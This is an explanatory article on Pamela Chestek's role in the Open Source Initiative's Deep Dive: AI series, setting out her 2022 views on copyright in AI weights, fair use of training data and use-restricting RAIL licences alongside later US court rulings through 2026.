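# Pamela Chestek in the Open Source Initiative's Deep Dive: AI series, 2022–2023

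## Who Pamela Chestek is and what she did in the series

Pamela Chestek is an American lawyer who specialises in open-source software, copyright and trademarks. From 2019 to 2025 she was a director of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition, which sets the conditions a software licence must meet to count as open source. In 2022 OSI began Deep Dive: AI, a series of podcasts, panels, webinars and workshops on what "open source" could mean for artificial intelligence. OSI held a second round in 2023 and used it to start drafting a separate Open Source AI Definition. It issued version 1.0 in October 2024.

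Chestek took part in both rounds, but her recorded arguments about copyright and AI all come from a podcast interview in August 2022 and a legal panel that October.

### Career and roles at OSI

Chestek has worked in open source since 2008, when she joined Red Hat, a company that sells support and services for software that anyone may copy. She was its senior intellectual property attorney until 2012, when she left to start her own practice, Chestek Legal, in Raleigh, North Carolina, according to FOSS Force's *After Last Year's Hack, OSI Elects New Board Members Without Incident*. Ten years later, people still asked her how Red Hat made money from free software, as she recalled in the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 1*, the transcript of her podcast interview. She had also been an in-house lawyer at Reebok and Progress Software, and she is board-certified in trademark law and writes a blog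 on intellectual property cases, according to *Pamela Chestek*, her speaker page for the European open-source conference FOSDEM.

By the time of the interview, Chestek's practice included machine learning work. One client was training models for a company that did not want its dataset reused for anyone else, because it hoped exclusive data would give it a commercial edge. She compared this to proprietary software development, in which firms repeat each other's work because they don't share it.

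OSI's affiliate members, which are non-profits and software projects, elected Chestek to its board in 2019. The Document Foundation, the body behind the LibreOffice office suite, nominated her, and she came first among the affiliate candidates with 29 votes, one more than the runner-up, according to the Open Source Initiative's *2019 OSI Board Election Results* (2019). Her first term began on 1 April 2019. The affiliates re-elected her in 2022, and her second term ran from 1 April 2022 to 31 March 2025, according to her candidate page, the Open Source Initiative's *Pamela Chestek*. OSI's bylaws allow a director at most six consecutive years, as FOSS Force reported at the time, so the second term took her to the limit.

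The board's minutes fit these dates. The minutes for 21 March still list her as a director and record a motion thanking her for her work on licensing and for helping to turn OSI from a volunteer body into a professionally staffed one (Open Source Initiative, 2025). The minutes from four weeks later no longer list her, but they record a vote to invite her to join the board's licence committee (Open Source Initiative, 2025). She was therefore a director during both rounds of Deep Dive: AI and when OSI issued the finished definition.

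Chestek had chaired the licence committee while on the board. The committee runs the public review of new licences and recommends to the board whether to approve them. As chair, she introduced written summaries of the conclusions that reviewers on OSI's mailing list had reached about each licence. At her last meeting as a director, she moved to approve the OSC License, a German-language text that a government had requested to suit local regulations, and the board agreed.

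These roles affect how to read her 2022 remarks. She spoke about copyright as a US lawyer, forecasting what American courts might decide, and warned at the start of the interview that other countries might well differ. OSI published the podcast with a notice that speakers gave their personal views. But when she discussed restrictions on use, she said "we" to mean OSI, and she was explaining a policy that she helped to apply.

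### How an open-source licence works

An open-source licence depends on copyright. US law gives the author of an original program the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute it, without registration. Anyone else who does these things infringes the copyright unless they have permission or an exception applies. One exception is fair use, a US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts decide case by case whether it applies.

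A licence is a grant of permission. A conventional software company sells licences to individual customers, while an open-source author attaches a standard licence to the code, giving everyone permission in advance to use and change the program freely if they keep to its conditions. Anyone who breaks the conditions loses that permission, and the author can then sue for infringement.

Open-source licences are either permissive or copyleft, depending on how much they require in return. Under the MIT licence, a common permissive licence, a company may improve the code and sell the result as a closed product if it keeps the original copyright notice and the licence text. Under a copyleft licence such as the GNU General Public License, the company could still sell its improved version, but it would have to give its customers the source code and let them copy and change it on the same terms. Chestek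 described copyleft as "a hack on copyright", in which the author uses an exclusive right to stop anyone else from making the work exclusive.

All of this depends on a copyright existing. If nobody has exclusive rights in a work, the public needs no permission to copy it, and a licence's conditions can't be enforced through copyright. A contract might still bind a person who agreed to it, but not a stranger who obtained a copy elsewhere. Whether copyright exists matters a great deal for some parts of an AI system, but hardly at all for ordinary software, since courts have long accepted that copyright covers code.

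OSI approves both permissive and copyleft licences. It owns no trademark on "open source", so its authority comes mostly from custom and partly from court rulings. FOSS Force noted that a federal appeals court upheld a finding that it was false advertising to call software "open source" when its licence was not.

The Open Source Definition does not allow field-of-use restrictions, which are licence terms that forbid using a work for certain purposes. A licence that allows research but prohibits commercial use does not qualify, and neither does one that prohibits military use. OSI explained in *Towards a definition of "Open Artificial Intelligence"* (2023) that open source is meant to give users control over their own software, and that a restriction on purposes implies they must ask a gatekeeper before they proceed. If a licence bans "medical use", for example, a researcher who wants to run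 the program on hospital billing records has to ask the licensor whether billing counts, and the licensor can refuse or not reply. Chestek's own reason for rejecting these restrictions, that nobody can reliably draw the line between good and bad uses, comes from the same tradition.

Bans on particular uses can also be impractical, because a modern program may combine hundreds of components by different authors. If each author banned different uses, anyone who ran the program would have to comply with every ban.

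The rule prevents authors from using an open-source licence to keep their work from people whose aims they detest. Criminal law still applies to those people, but the licence adds nothing to it. Some AI developers consider this too great a drawback and have turned to RAIL ("responsible AI") licences, which let people share a model but forbid listed uses.

### What an AI system adds

The licensing scheme suits ordinary programs because a program is mainly source code, the text that programmers write and edit. Anyone who has the source code and permission to change it has nearly everything needed to understand and adapt the program. OSI has therefore been able to judge licences without judging the software itself. A contributor to the OSI forum thread on *Draft v.0.0.8 of the Open Source AI Definition* explained that OSI assumes a program under an approved licence is open source, but conceded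 that this does not carry over to machine learning, where the "program" is more than code.

A spam filter is a simple example of the difference. In his interview with Chestek, Stefano Maffulli, OSI's executive director, brought up SpamAssassin, a long-established filter from the Apache Software Foundation. The user gives it a set of unwanted emails and a set of wanted ones, and the software uses them to work out how to sort new mail.

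Suppose a simplified filter of this kind has one pile of 100 unwanted emails and another of 100 wanted ones. "Lottery" occurs in 40 of the unwanted emails and 1 of the wanted ones, so the program stores the ratio 40 for that word. "Meeting" occurs in 2 unwanted emails and 20 wanted ones, so its ratio is 0.1. When a new message contains both words, the program multiplies the two ratios and gets 4. If half of all mail is spam and the words occur independently of each other, the odds are 4 to 1 that the message is spam.

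This filter has three parts. The code is the instructions for counting, dividing and multiplying. The emails are the training data. The stored ratios (40, 0.1 and one for every other word) are the weights, also called parameters. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine a model's outputs. A large language model has the same three parts, but it has billions of weights and computes them in a far more elaborate way.

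The law may treat each part differently. A person wrote the code, so copyright covers it and an open-source licence works as usual. The senders of the emails may hold copyright in what they wrote, and privacy law may protect what the messages reveal, so the developer of the filter usually has no right to license the emails to the public. After a 2023 workshop in Portland, OSI noted in its *Takeaways from the "Defining Open AI" community workshop* that many different laws cover data and that they often vary between countries. A machine, not a person, calculated the weights, such as the 40 and the 0.1, from other people's text. When Chestek spoke in 2022, no court had settled whether copyright protects such numbers.

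Nobody had needed to answer the question for SpamAssassin. Debian, a volunteer project that distributes a free operating system, ships the filter without a trained model because every user gets different spam and can train their own. Maffulli admitted that he had installed it for years without thinking about who owned the resulting model. But few people can afford to train a large model, and its developer either distributes the weights or keeps them and charges for access. Someone who receives only the code cannot run the system. Someone who also has the weights can run and adjust it, but still cannot check what went into it.

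Debian's developers had noticed the problem before the Open Source Initiative (OSI) did. *Brief update about software freedom and artificial intelligence* (2023), a message to a Debian mailing list, complained that AI had blurred the boundary between code and data, and that people could now read open-source licences in ways that defeat their purpose. Its writer had raised the problem there several years earlier and had drafted a policy on machine learning. OSI made a similar point when it opened its own inquiry, conceding in *Welcome to Deep Dive AI* (2022) that AI challenged the terms "program" and "source code", on which its definition relies.

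### Her appearances in the series

What set the inquiry off was Copilot, GitHub's code-writing assistant. Maffulli said in Datanami's *Rethinking Open for AI* (2023) that its announcement had alerted him to new copyright problems. GitHub also sponsored the podcast, though OSI stated that no sponsor could approve or reject its content. OSI planned the 2022 round in three stages, with podcast interviews first, four panels in October and a report at the end of the year. The report came out a little late. Chestek's part in the two rounds was as follows:

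- 16 August 2022: OSI releases Maffulli's interview with her on copyright and AI.
- 18 October 2022: she speaks on the legal panel, the third of the four.
- February 2023: OSI publishes its report on the 2022 round and quotes her in it.
- 21 June 2023: she attends the first drafting meeting for the new definition, in San Francisco.
- 17 October 2023: she is on the programme of OSI's track at All Things Open, a conference in Raleigh, with a session called "Open Source 201".
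- Autumn 2023: OSI credits her with a change of wording in draft 0.0.3 of the definition.

The other speakers on her panel had quite different concerns. According to the Open Source Initiative's transcript, *Focusing on legal aspects of AI*, they were Danish Contractor, an AI researcher who chaired the initiative behind the RAIL licences; Jennifer Lee of the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington State, who worked on surveillance; and Adrin Jalali, a machine-learning engineer at the AI company Hugging Face. Maffulli introduced only Chestek as a specialist in intellectual property law.

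The record for 2023 is much thinner. OSI named Chestek as one of three board members who "weighed in" at the San Francisco meeting, but its account quoted participants anonymously, so none of the quotations can safely be credited to her. The conference schedule from All Things Open (2023) gives only the title and time of her session and assigns that afternoon's two working sessions on the AI definition to Maffulli and Mer Joyce of the consultancy Do Big Good.

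Chestek was also not among the announced speakers for the webinars that made up most of the 2023 round. The Open Source Initiative (2023) named 29 people, including Contractor, in its press release of 11 September, for sessions between 26 September and 12 October.

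## August 2022: which parts of an AI system copyright protects

In the August 2022 interview, Chestek argued that US copyright covers the code people write to train a model but probably not the model the code produces. Her argument relied on two long-standing requirements, that a work have a human author and that the author put some creativity into it.

### Human authorship and creativity

Chestek's first example was the monkey selfie, a picture that a grinning monkey supposedly took of itself with a photographer's camera. In the Open Source Initiative's transcript, she recalled that the US Copyright Office refused to register the picture because no person had taken it. She said it also rejected a text that the claimant said the Holy Spirit had written through them. She wasn't sure whether the Office or a court had decided these cases. The Compendium, the Office's registration manual, lists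 a photograph taken by a monkey and a song credited to the Holy Spirit among the works the Office will not register.

Using a machine does not by itself rule out copyright. Chestek pointed out that people make protected drawings with graphics programs such as Inkscape and Gimp. She read out the Compendium's test, which dates back to a 1966 statement. The test is whether a person conceived and executed the work, with the computer as an "assisting instrument", or the machine did. She agreed with Maffulli that pictures from DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, probably had no copyright.

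The creativity requirement is uneven in practice. Photographs qualify easily, although the photographer may only press a button. Yet the Copyright Office once refused Chestek's application to register a famous monumental sculpture because it found the work insufficiently creative.

Copyright does not protect something that lacks creativity, however much work went into it. Some lower courts used to protect collections of facts because of the labour involved, a theory called "sweat of the brow". The Supreme Court rejected it in 1991 in *Feist v. Rural Telephone*, ruling that a phone company had no copyright in an alphabetical list of its subscribers' names, towns and numbers. Chestek expected people to find this difficult to accept for AI, since developers spend so much time and money on training and adjusting models. She said that it "just isn't true" that whoever creates something must have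 exclusive rights in it, but that many people believe this.

### Code, models and programs that rewrite themselves

These rules clearly protect the training code, but Chestek thought copyright would probably not cover the result of running data through an algorithm.

Maffulli offered SpamAssassin as a test case. In the simplified version described earlier, a programmer decided how the filter would count and divide, but nobody decided that the word "lottery" should get a ratio of 40. Anyone who ran the same program on the same emails would get the same number, which leaves no room for personal expression. Chestek considered the filter's model unprotected because "the creative aspect of the work is in the software".

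She found it harder to say what happens when software changes its own code in response to data. Suppose a person writes 1,000 lines and the program later rewrites 200 of them. In principle, copyright would cover the 800 surviving lines and not the 200 new ones. But a court would need to know who or what wrote each line, and the program might have made small edits inside lines that a person wrote.

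This problem arises when a programmer accepts some suggestions from an assistant such as Copilot and reworks others. It doesn't arise when an ordinary neural network is trained, because training changes the weights and leaves the source code unchanged.

### The argument for protecting a model

Chestek also described the argument she would make "as an aggressive lawyer" for someone who wanted copyright in a model. US law can protect a collection if its compiler was creative in selecting, coordinating or arranging the contents, even if the compiler owns none of them. An editor who publishes every poem by one author has made no creative choice and gets no copyright in the collection, but one who picks out the poems about sadness and orders them by mood might.

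Someone who trains a spam filter could likewise argue that the model is a human work because they made a creative choice of good and bad emails. Chestek said she would make this argument but did not know how successful it would be.

There are good reasons to doubt that selecting the training emails earns a user copyright in the model, even if it could earn copyright in the dataset. A user who feeds in an entire inbox and junk folder makes no selection, like the editor of a poet's complete poems. A user who handpicks 200 messages has a better claim, but mainly to the collection of messages. An anthology editor's copyright covers the choice and order of the poems, and a rival infringes it by copying that choice and order. Someone who copies the filter's ratios gets no list of emails, and many different sets of emails would produce a ratio of 40 for "lottery".

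Even copyright in a dataset may protect little. At the October panel, Chestek gave the example of weather data. Nobody owns an individual reading, and any copyright in the compilation would be "very thin", covering only how someone had selected and arranged the readings.

### AlphaFold's parameters

The panel returned to models when an audience member named Emily asked about AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. She said that a Creative Commons licence had banned commercial use of its parameters until a recent change allowed it. She asked whether copyright was a suitable way to protect such numbers.

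Chestek first said she had no idea, then said "my inclination is there's no copyright protection of parameters", according to the Open Source Initiative's transcript. She didn't know AlphaFold, and asked why anyone would license parameters. Some licensors might want to reassure users and others to exclude them. She expected some people to claim more than the law allowed, and said courts would in theory correct them.

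Danish Contractor, the researcher who chaired the RAIL initiative, replied that developers think a great deal before they arrive at a set of weights. They choose the architecture (the structure of the network), the data, how long to train, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the batch size (how many examples the program processes at a time). He said he could not have produced the model without that time and effort.

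He also appealed to common practice, since researchers already released models under licences that treated them as copyrightable, including Meta's OPT-175B and the BigScience project's language model BLOOM. He had said earlier that if a court disagreed, it would turn many of the community's arguments "upside down". But he said he was not a lawyer and did not know how courts would classify a model.

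Under *Feist*, the effort described in Contractor's reply is not a basis for copyright. Even if a training run costs millions of dollars, that expense doesn't make the result protectable, just as the phone company's work didn't make its list protectable.

His point about choices is stronger, because copyright protects creative choices. But it does not cover ideas or methods, and Chestek had told the panel that this rule would matter when courts examined AI. A developer who halves the learning rate because training has become unstable is solving an engineering problem. Choosing an architecture may take more imagination, but the developer expresses that choice in code, and copyright in the code does not automatically extend to numbers computed with it.

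The anthology argument could still apply to the choice of data. It is weak for a model trained on as much of the web as its developer could collect. A developer who chose a small set of texts to give a model a particular literary voice would have a better case, but would still have to show that the weights themselves contain that creative selection.

The appeal to common practice is a weak argument, because a licence cannot create a copyright that does not exist. Contractor had a practical interest in what copyright protects, because the restrictions in a RAIL licence work only if the licensor has some right to enforce. He later suggested that developers could rely on contract law instead.

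### Licensing what copyright may not cover

Despite her doubts, Chestek told the panel that applying a licence was probably the safest course while the law remained unclear. Users then don't have to work out whether copyright exists or ask for permission, and they can point to the licence if a dispute goes to court. She was speaking mainly about datasets, but the reasoning applies equally to weights.

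In the interview she had described a drawback of licensing things that copyright may not protect. A licence implies that the work is copyrightable and that people need permission to use it, so the more often developers license such things, the less people will assume is free for everyone. If most published weights carry a licence, a company that finds some without one may avoid using them, even if nobody has the right to stop it.

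Many models have no licence. Toscano (2025), in *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, analysed about 20,000 models on Hugging Face, found by searching for the tags "open" and "open source". He put the share without a licence at "about half" in one place and "nearly 60%" in another, and the share under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, at around 23%. He warned that the search had included some models that didn't belong.

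Toscano considered missing licences a problem because users can't easily tell what they're allowed to do. If Chestek's tentative view is right, users may already be free to copy the weights under US copyright law, although they would still need permission for any accompanying code. Few users can be confident enough of that to build a business on it, which supports her advice to apply a licence.

### If models have no copyright

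Chestek also asked whether supporters of open source should want copyright in models. She suggested that copyleft was a workaround for a right that perhaps should never have applied to software. If weights are free of copyright, anyone who has them can copy and change them without a licence, and she wondered whether this might be "a great outcome for us". OSI returned to her question when it began drafting its definition.

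She acknowledged the drawback that the licence would no longer be an instrument of control "for purposes of good". A university that published a model, for example, could not rely on copyleft to make a company share the improved weights it sold.

Companies would lose their exclusive rights too, and Chestek expected them to control access instead. Museums already do this when they ban photography as a condition of entry, even though copyright has expired in most of the paintings on their walls. Some open-source businesses withhold the ready-to-run version of a program until the customer pays. Cloud services make controlling access much easier, because customers can use a program without receiving a copy. Maffulli thought OpenAI was already doing something like this by charging for access to its models.

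Even if copyright does not protect weights, a company can prevent outsiders from copying them by keeping them on its own servers, which limits how much freedom the public would gain. The lack of copyright would mostly affect weights that developers choose to publish, and it might discourage some developers from publishing them.

### Where law and practice stood in late 2026

Later decisions in the US support Chestek's starting point. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that the author of a copyrighted work must be human. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had applied to register a picture with his AI system as its sole author. That year the Copyright Office also concluded that prompts alone generally do not make a user the author of an AI system's output, though a person's creative arrangement or editing of the output can be protected. Both decisions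 dealt with the output of AI systems and left open whether copyright covers weights.

Some scholars share Chestek's view of weights. In a mailing list message, Tilman (2025) cited a policy paper in which Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued that weights "are largely not copyrightable". He also quoted a footnote from another legal paper, which observed that many developers release models under licences that make sense only if there is something copyrightable to license.

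European law may offer developers another route. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (2024) raised the possibility that weights qualify as databases. The EU gives database makers a special right that requires substantial investment but not creativity, so the effort Contractor described could count toward it. But the EU's highest court has held that the investment must go into obtaining or checking existing data, not creating new data. Developers would therefore have to argue that training obtains the weights rather than creates them, which seems difficult.

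Licensing advice has started to reflect these doubts. In 2025, LF AI & Data, part of the Linux Foundation, recommended software licences for a model's code and open data licences for its weights. The Linux Foundation also developed OpenMDW, a single permissive licence for everything in a model release. It grants permission under copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights, so a developer does not need to know which of them applies to the weights. The Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 in May, when the chipmaker NVIDIA agreed to use it for four families of models.

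In *For Approval* (2026), Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation asked OSI that August to approve version 1.1 as an open-source licence. The request revived the question of what copyright protects in an AI system on OSI's mailing list. John Colagioia (2026), who is not a lawyer, argued that models could not qualify for US copyright because they consist of mathematical formulas and no human makes them, and asked what rights the licence would then grant. A reply in *For Approval* pointed out that releases would probably include other works that copyright does cover, and that the licence also granted database rights.

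Chestek also joined the discussion, but her objections did not depend on whether copyright covers weights. One was to a clause that makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the materials. In *For Approval*, Chestek (2026) called this impossible, particularly when the developer does not disclose the training data, and feared that a developer could end the licence of a user who failed to do it. Dolan answered that the clause only allocates risk and imposes no duty. Chestek was open to approving version 1.0 if the drafters made that explicit.

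She opposed version 1.1 because it ends the licence of anyone who sues for copyright infringement over the materials, whereas version 1.0 applied this rule only to patent suits. A developer might include a programmer's MIT-licensed package in a model release and break the MIT licence. Chestek pointed out that if the programmer also used the model, they would lose the right to use it by suing the developer. She considered this worse than the patent rule because copyright infringement requires copying, which is a deliberate act. Dolan replied that the programmer could still sue and seek every remedy, and would hardly want to keep using a model they were challenging in court as unlawful.

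How much the programmer would lose depends partly on whether copyright covers weights, a question Chestek discussed in 2022. If it does not, the programmer might need no copyright licence to keep using the weights, and would lose permission only for the developer's code and other protected materials. The developer could still argue that a contract applies, because OpenMDW states that anyone who exercises the rights it grants agrees to its terms.

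## October 2022: permission to train, and licences that restrict use

Chestek found training data more troubling than models. Some of her clients trained their own models but still had to find data. According to the Open Source Initiative's transcript of the August interview, she gave the example of photographs, which copyright covers. She didn't know where the large collections came from or whether the photographers had agreed.

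### Data taken without permission

Chestek asked whether training a model on photographs without permission would "taint" the model. She wondered whether other people could safely use it if the developer then released it under the MIT licence, perhaps because training had "sanitized" it enough, but she had no answer.

The MIT licence can't settle the matter, because developers can only license rights they hold. If the photographers gave the developer no permission, the developer can't pass any on. The risk to someone who downloads the model depends on what the weights contain. The developer copied the photographs to train on them, but a person who downloads the weights copies no photographs if the weights hold only general patterns. If the weights can reproduce a particular photograph, they may count as a copy of it, and anyone who shares them may infringe.

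At the October panel, Chestek said that no single answer would fit every dataset. Copyright clearly covers artwork, whereas her weather data would have a thin copyright at most. She added that training takes apart the arrangement that such a copyright protects. A developer who trains a forecasting model on published temperatures needs the facts and not the layout of the tables, though copying a whole dataset might still infringe the compiler's rights in the selection.

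### Whether training is fair use

The day before the panel, a client told Chestek that a speaker from IBM had called training datasets fair use. "Not so quick," she replied. She thought the claim came from a single precedent about Google's search results, and she had seen that the recording industry was already claiming that training on its music was infringement. According to the Open Source Initiative's transcript, she told the panel that she would not advise a client building a business on such data that they were "home free".

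Later in the discussion she gave a practical reason for caution, which was that only courts can say whether something is fair use, and the parties don't find out until the end of the lawsuit. She said Google and Oracle, which had fought over Google's copying of Java code, had spent a hundred million dollars to get a ruling.

Courts weigh four factors in deciding fair use: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. Under the first factor they ask whether the use is transformative, meaning it gives the material a new purpose or character. Chestek thought the argument that training is transformative was much stronger than the same argument for police copying people's photographs to identify a face. She did not consider the police use transformative, because they would only be comparing images. Fair use might therefore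 allow machine learning but not police matching, an outcome she thought would suit Jennifer Lee, the panellist who worked on surveillance.

It would give the people in the photographs only limited help, because copyright in a photograph normally belongs to the photographer. The people shown usually can't sue for infringement, and the photographer could sell the police a licence. Lee was concerned about people losing control of their data and was working on privacy and surveillance laws to address that.

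Chestek also saw a drawback in requiring permission. If owners can refuse, the dataset contains only what people volunteer, which may not be the best material for training. She asked whether Copilot would be a well-trained model if it learned only from open-source code and never from proprietary software. She could see the value of not letting owners refuse, and believed other countries were taking that approach. In August she had said from memory that the EU allowed data mining only for non-commercial use, but the EU's 2019 copyright directive also lets companies mine works they can lawfully access, unless the owner opts out.

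Proprietary software is a weak example, because companies usually keep their source code secret and fair use doesn't entitle anyone to see it. Her argument is stronger for books, news and music, where developers can easily get copies and lack only permission.

### Licences written before AI training

Adrin Jalali, the engineer from Hugging Face, pointed out that most of the code behind Copilot probably had a licence. He saw licensing his own software as a form of consent, but he had never considered whether another organisation should be allowed to train a model on it and profit. He asked whether open-source and Creative Commons licences should answer that question, or whether authors should wait for the courts. Chestek replied with her point about volunteered data and did not say whether she would change the licences.

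New licence wording about training might achieve little. If training is fair use, developers don't need a copyright licence and can ignore its terms, unless a contract binds them. If training is not fair use, open-source licences already permit use for any purpose, and the dispute would be about whether the developer met conditions such as crediting the author. A clause prohibiting training would be a field-of-use restriction, so the licence would no longer count as open source.

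Programmers who had published open-source code later sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. They alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without the copyright notices and licence terms, and they relied on a US law against removing or altering such information. In September 2026, Judge Miller rejected this claim for a federal appeals court in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), reasoning that Copilot creates new works that never contained the notices. The appeal did not cover fair use or the programmers' claims for breach of contract, so it left Jalali's question about consent unanswered.

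### Models that memorise their data

Jalali also objected to treating the licence for a model's weights as separate from the licence for its data. He called very large models "in effect a database", because they memorise well and people can extract much of the dataset from the weights. He asked how developers can release the model if they aren't allowed to release the data.

This is a serious problem for any approach that treats code, data and weights separately, but it doesn't refute Chestek's view of authorship. A developer whose model memorises a song has not written anything and gains no copyright from it, but the songwriter may still have rights in the lyrics that the weights can reproduce. Weights with no copyright of their own are therefore not necessarily free for everyone to copy, which weakens Chestek's suggestion that the absence of copyright might be a great outcome for open source.

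The extent of the problem depends on the model. In the simplified spam filter, a ratio of 40 for "lottery" reveals almost nothing about any particular email, so the data and the weights are easy to separate. A large language model may recite some passages, but its weights usually take up far less storage than its training data and can't hold all of it word for word. Jalali gave no figures. Miller noted that the complaint against GitHub included examples of "essentially verbatim" copying, but these were allegations about particular pieces of code. Developers can start by judging the parts separately, but they also need to check what their weights can reproduce, including private information. A model that repeats someone's medical history can harm that person even if nobody owns copyright in it.

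### What US courts have decided since

In September 2026, almost four years after the panel, a US appeals court ruled on fair use in AI training for the first time, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The defendant, Ross Intelligence, had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each pairing a question with passages labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor based the questions on thousands of headnotes, short summaries of points of law that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service.

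In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves held that copyright covered Westlaw's headnotes and that Ross's use of them was not fair, because its purpose was very similar and Ross aimed to compete directly with Westlaw. Westlaw's editors generally follow the wording of the court opinions, which nobody owns, but the court still found a "creative spark" in their summaries. Developers therefore can't assume that material based on public documents is as free to use as weather readings. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the court's handling of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

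Developers of large language models had done better in two district court rulings in June 2025:

- **Bartz v. Anthropic:** Judge William Alsup held that training on copyrighted books was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not, as reported in Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, which LexisNexis described as the largest known copyright payout in US history.
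- **Kadrey v. Meta:** Judge Vince Chhabria found Meta's use of thirteen authors' books highly transformative and ruled for Meta because the authors had no evidence of market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). In a summary from July 2026, law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) read the decision as meaning that such training is usually not fair use and that Meta won because of "poor lawyering". At that point nobody had appealed the fair use ruling, and a trial on other issues was due.

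Other cases were still in progress in late 2026. In New York, OpenAI and its co-defendants asked a judge to rule for them without a trial. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, opposed this and argued that earlier rulings for Google and other search engines did not apply to AI training. CCIA, a technology industry group, called training fair use in *AI and Copyrights* (2026). In a California case over song lyrics, the judge seemed open to Anthropic's defence on 21 October (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*), but nine days later she called its arguments "slippery" (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). As of 5 November, US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*).

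Chestek's advice to clients has held up well. Ross shut down in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit, five years before the appeal ruling. Anthropic won on the question of training but still paid $1.5 billion because of how it had obtained the books.

On training itself, however, the IBM speaker was more accurate than her caution might suggest, at least for large language models. Both judges in 2025 ruled for the developer before trial. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm that represents defendants in the Copilot case, saw a consensus developing among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but noted sharp disagreements on other issues.

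The Ross case also shows that her contrast between training and comparing images is too simple to decide cases by itself. Ross trained a model, but the trial judge found the use not transformative because Ross was developing a competing research tool. The purpose of the product can matter as much as whether training took place. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, saw the ruling as a warning to companies whose models create new content. Ross's system only returned existing passages, so those companies can still argue that their cases are different.

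These rulings don't settle her question about taint, because they concern companies that trained models, not people who downloaded finished ones. Alsup judged the pirated library separately from the training, which suggests that an unlawful source does not automatically make the training unlawful. But the case settled, so no appeals court reviewed his reasoning.

### Whether licences should forbid harmful uses

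The panel's sharpest disagreement was about RAIL licences. Danish Contractor, who chaired the initiative behind them, argued that developers of AI need to restrict its use because they can't reliably fix it. A programmer can usually correct an error in ordinary code. If a model produces harmful text, its developer may be able to suppress that output, but retraining could break something else. He also thought that regulators would take a very long time to cover every possible use.

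Contractor gave the example of a sensor that doesn't recognise some skin colours. In a hand dryer, this excludes people but does limited harm. If another company used the same sensor to open doors for disabled people, the harm would be much greater. The developer could warn in its terms of use that it had not tested the sensor for other purposes, and could enforce those terms if a company ignored them.

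Chestek doubted that developers would enforce such terms, since they might "spend a ton of money to maybe achieve nothing". She said that open-source developers already had this problem, because violations of the GNU General Public License (GPL) were extremely common but only licensors could enforce the licence, and most had little motivation to do so. She thought people might worry more about the government than about a licensor.

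Contractor replied that people also break laws, and nobody treats that as a reason not to have them. Not everyone who misuses a model is malicious, and a start-up that reads the terms may drop a prohibited product without being sued.

He is probably right about companies that want to stay within the law, but they are not the main danger. A licence is unlikely to deter someone who uses a model to run a disinformation campaign. Such misuse may also be harder to detect than a GPL violation, because a company that breaks the GPL has to distribute a product, while a person can misuse a model on a private computer. Supporters of RAIL licences later acknowledged that enforcement needed work. A 2023 webinar with Contractor but without Chestek included calls for tools and standards to help with compliance and enforcement, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered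 OS AI Licenses?*.

Chestek also objected that restrictions give one owner too much power. She asked the panel to imagine Oracle or a religious organisation deciding which uses were appropriate, and called the idea "really frightening". American companies were already gaining control over people through the terms of use on their platforms.

Licence terms can make licensors too powerful even if licensors rarely enforce them. An owner who ignores most violations can still pursue a critic or a competitor, and cautious users will obey the terms even if nobody else does. This power is limited because each licence covers only one developer's model and users can choose another. The limit is weaker when only a few organisations can afford to train the best models.

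In August she had defended OSI's rule against such restrictions in similar terms. She called the question of good and evil "insoluble" and said people could use open-source software for evil. Part of her wished OSI could reject models trained on flawed data because of the harm they would do. "Maybe I'm too rigid in my thinking," she said, but she saw no way "to draw a different line for models" than for software.

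Contractor's point about fixing models is the best reason the panel heard for drawing a different line for them. It shows that models need more care than ordinary programs, but not that developers can define their harmful uses more clearly. Jalali thought it was easier to describe a model's intended use than to define harmful ones. For example, a shop might rank its customers by how often they return goods, and another team might then use the ranking to decide who can pay by invoice, although returning goods has nothing to do with fraud. A note on the model's intended use could prevent that mistake without prohibiting anything. Contractor answered that this doesn't work for a language model, which has no single intended use.

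### Who decides what counts as harm

Chestek asked Lee how to divide the task of controlling harm between regulation and licences. Lee asked in turn who gets to decide what is harmful. She said it was usually regulators, developers or users, and rarely the people harmed. Many of the people she worked with wanted some technologies never to be built, an option that neither a licence nor a safety rule normally gives them.

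Her question is a problem for both sides. A RAIL licence lets the developer decide which uses are harmful, while an open-source licence leaves that decision to each user, within the law. The people affected may have no say under either licence. Lee favoured laws that require transparency, consultation with affected communities, continued monitoring and a clear way to stop a system that causes harm.

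Jalali also thought that preventing harm was mainly a job for regulation, since some acts are wrong whether or not a developer permits them. Chestek would have liked to agree. In a perfect world, she said, the government would decide what was best for society, but she did not think the US had such a government. To her, the EU seemed to pay more attention to its citizens' interests. She opposed private control through licences but had no public alternative that she trusted, and she admitted that she had no answer.

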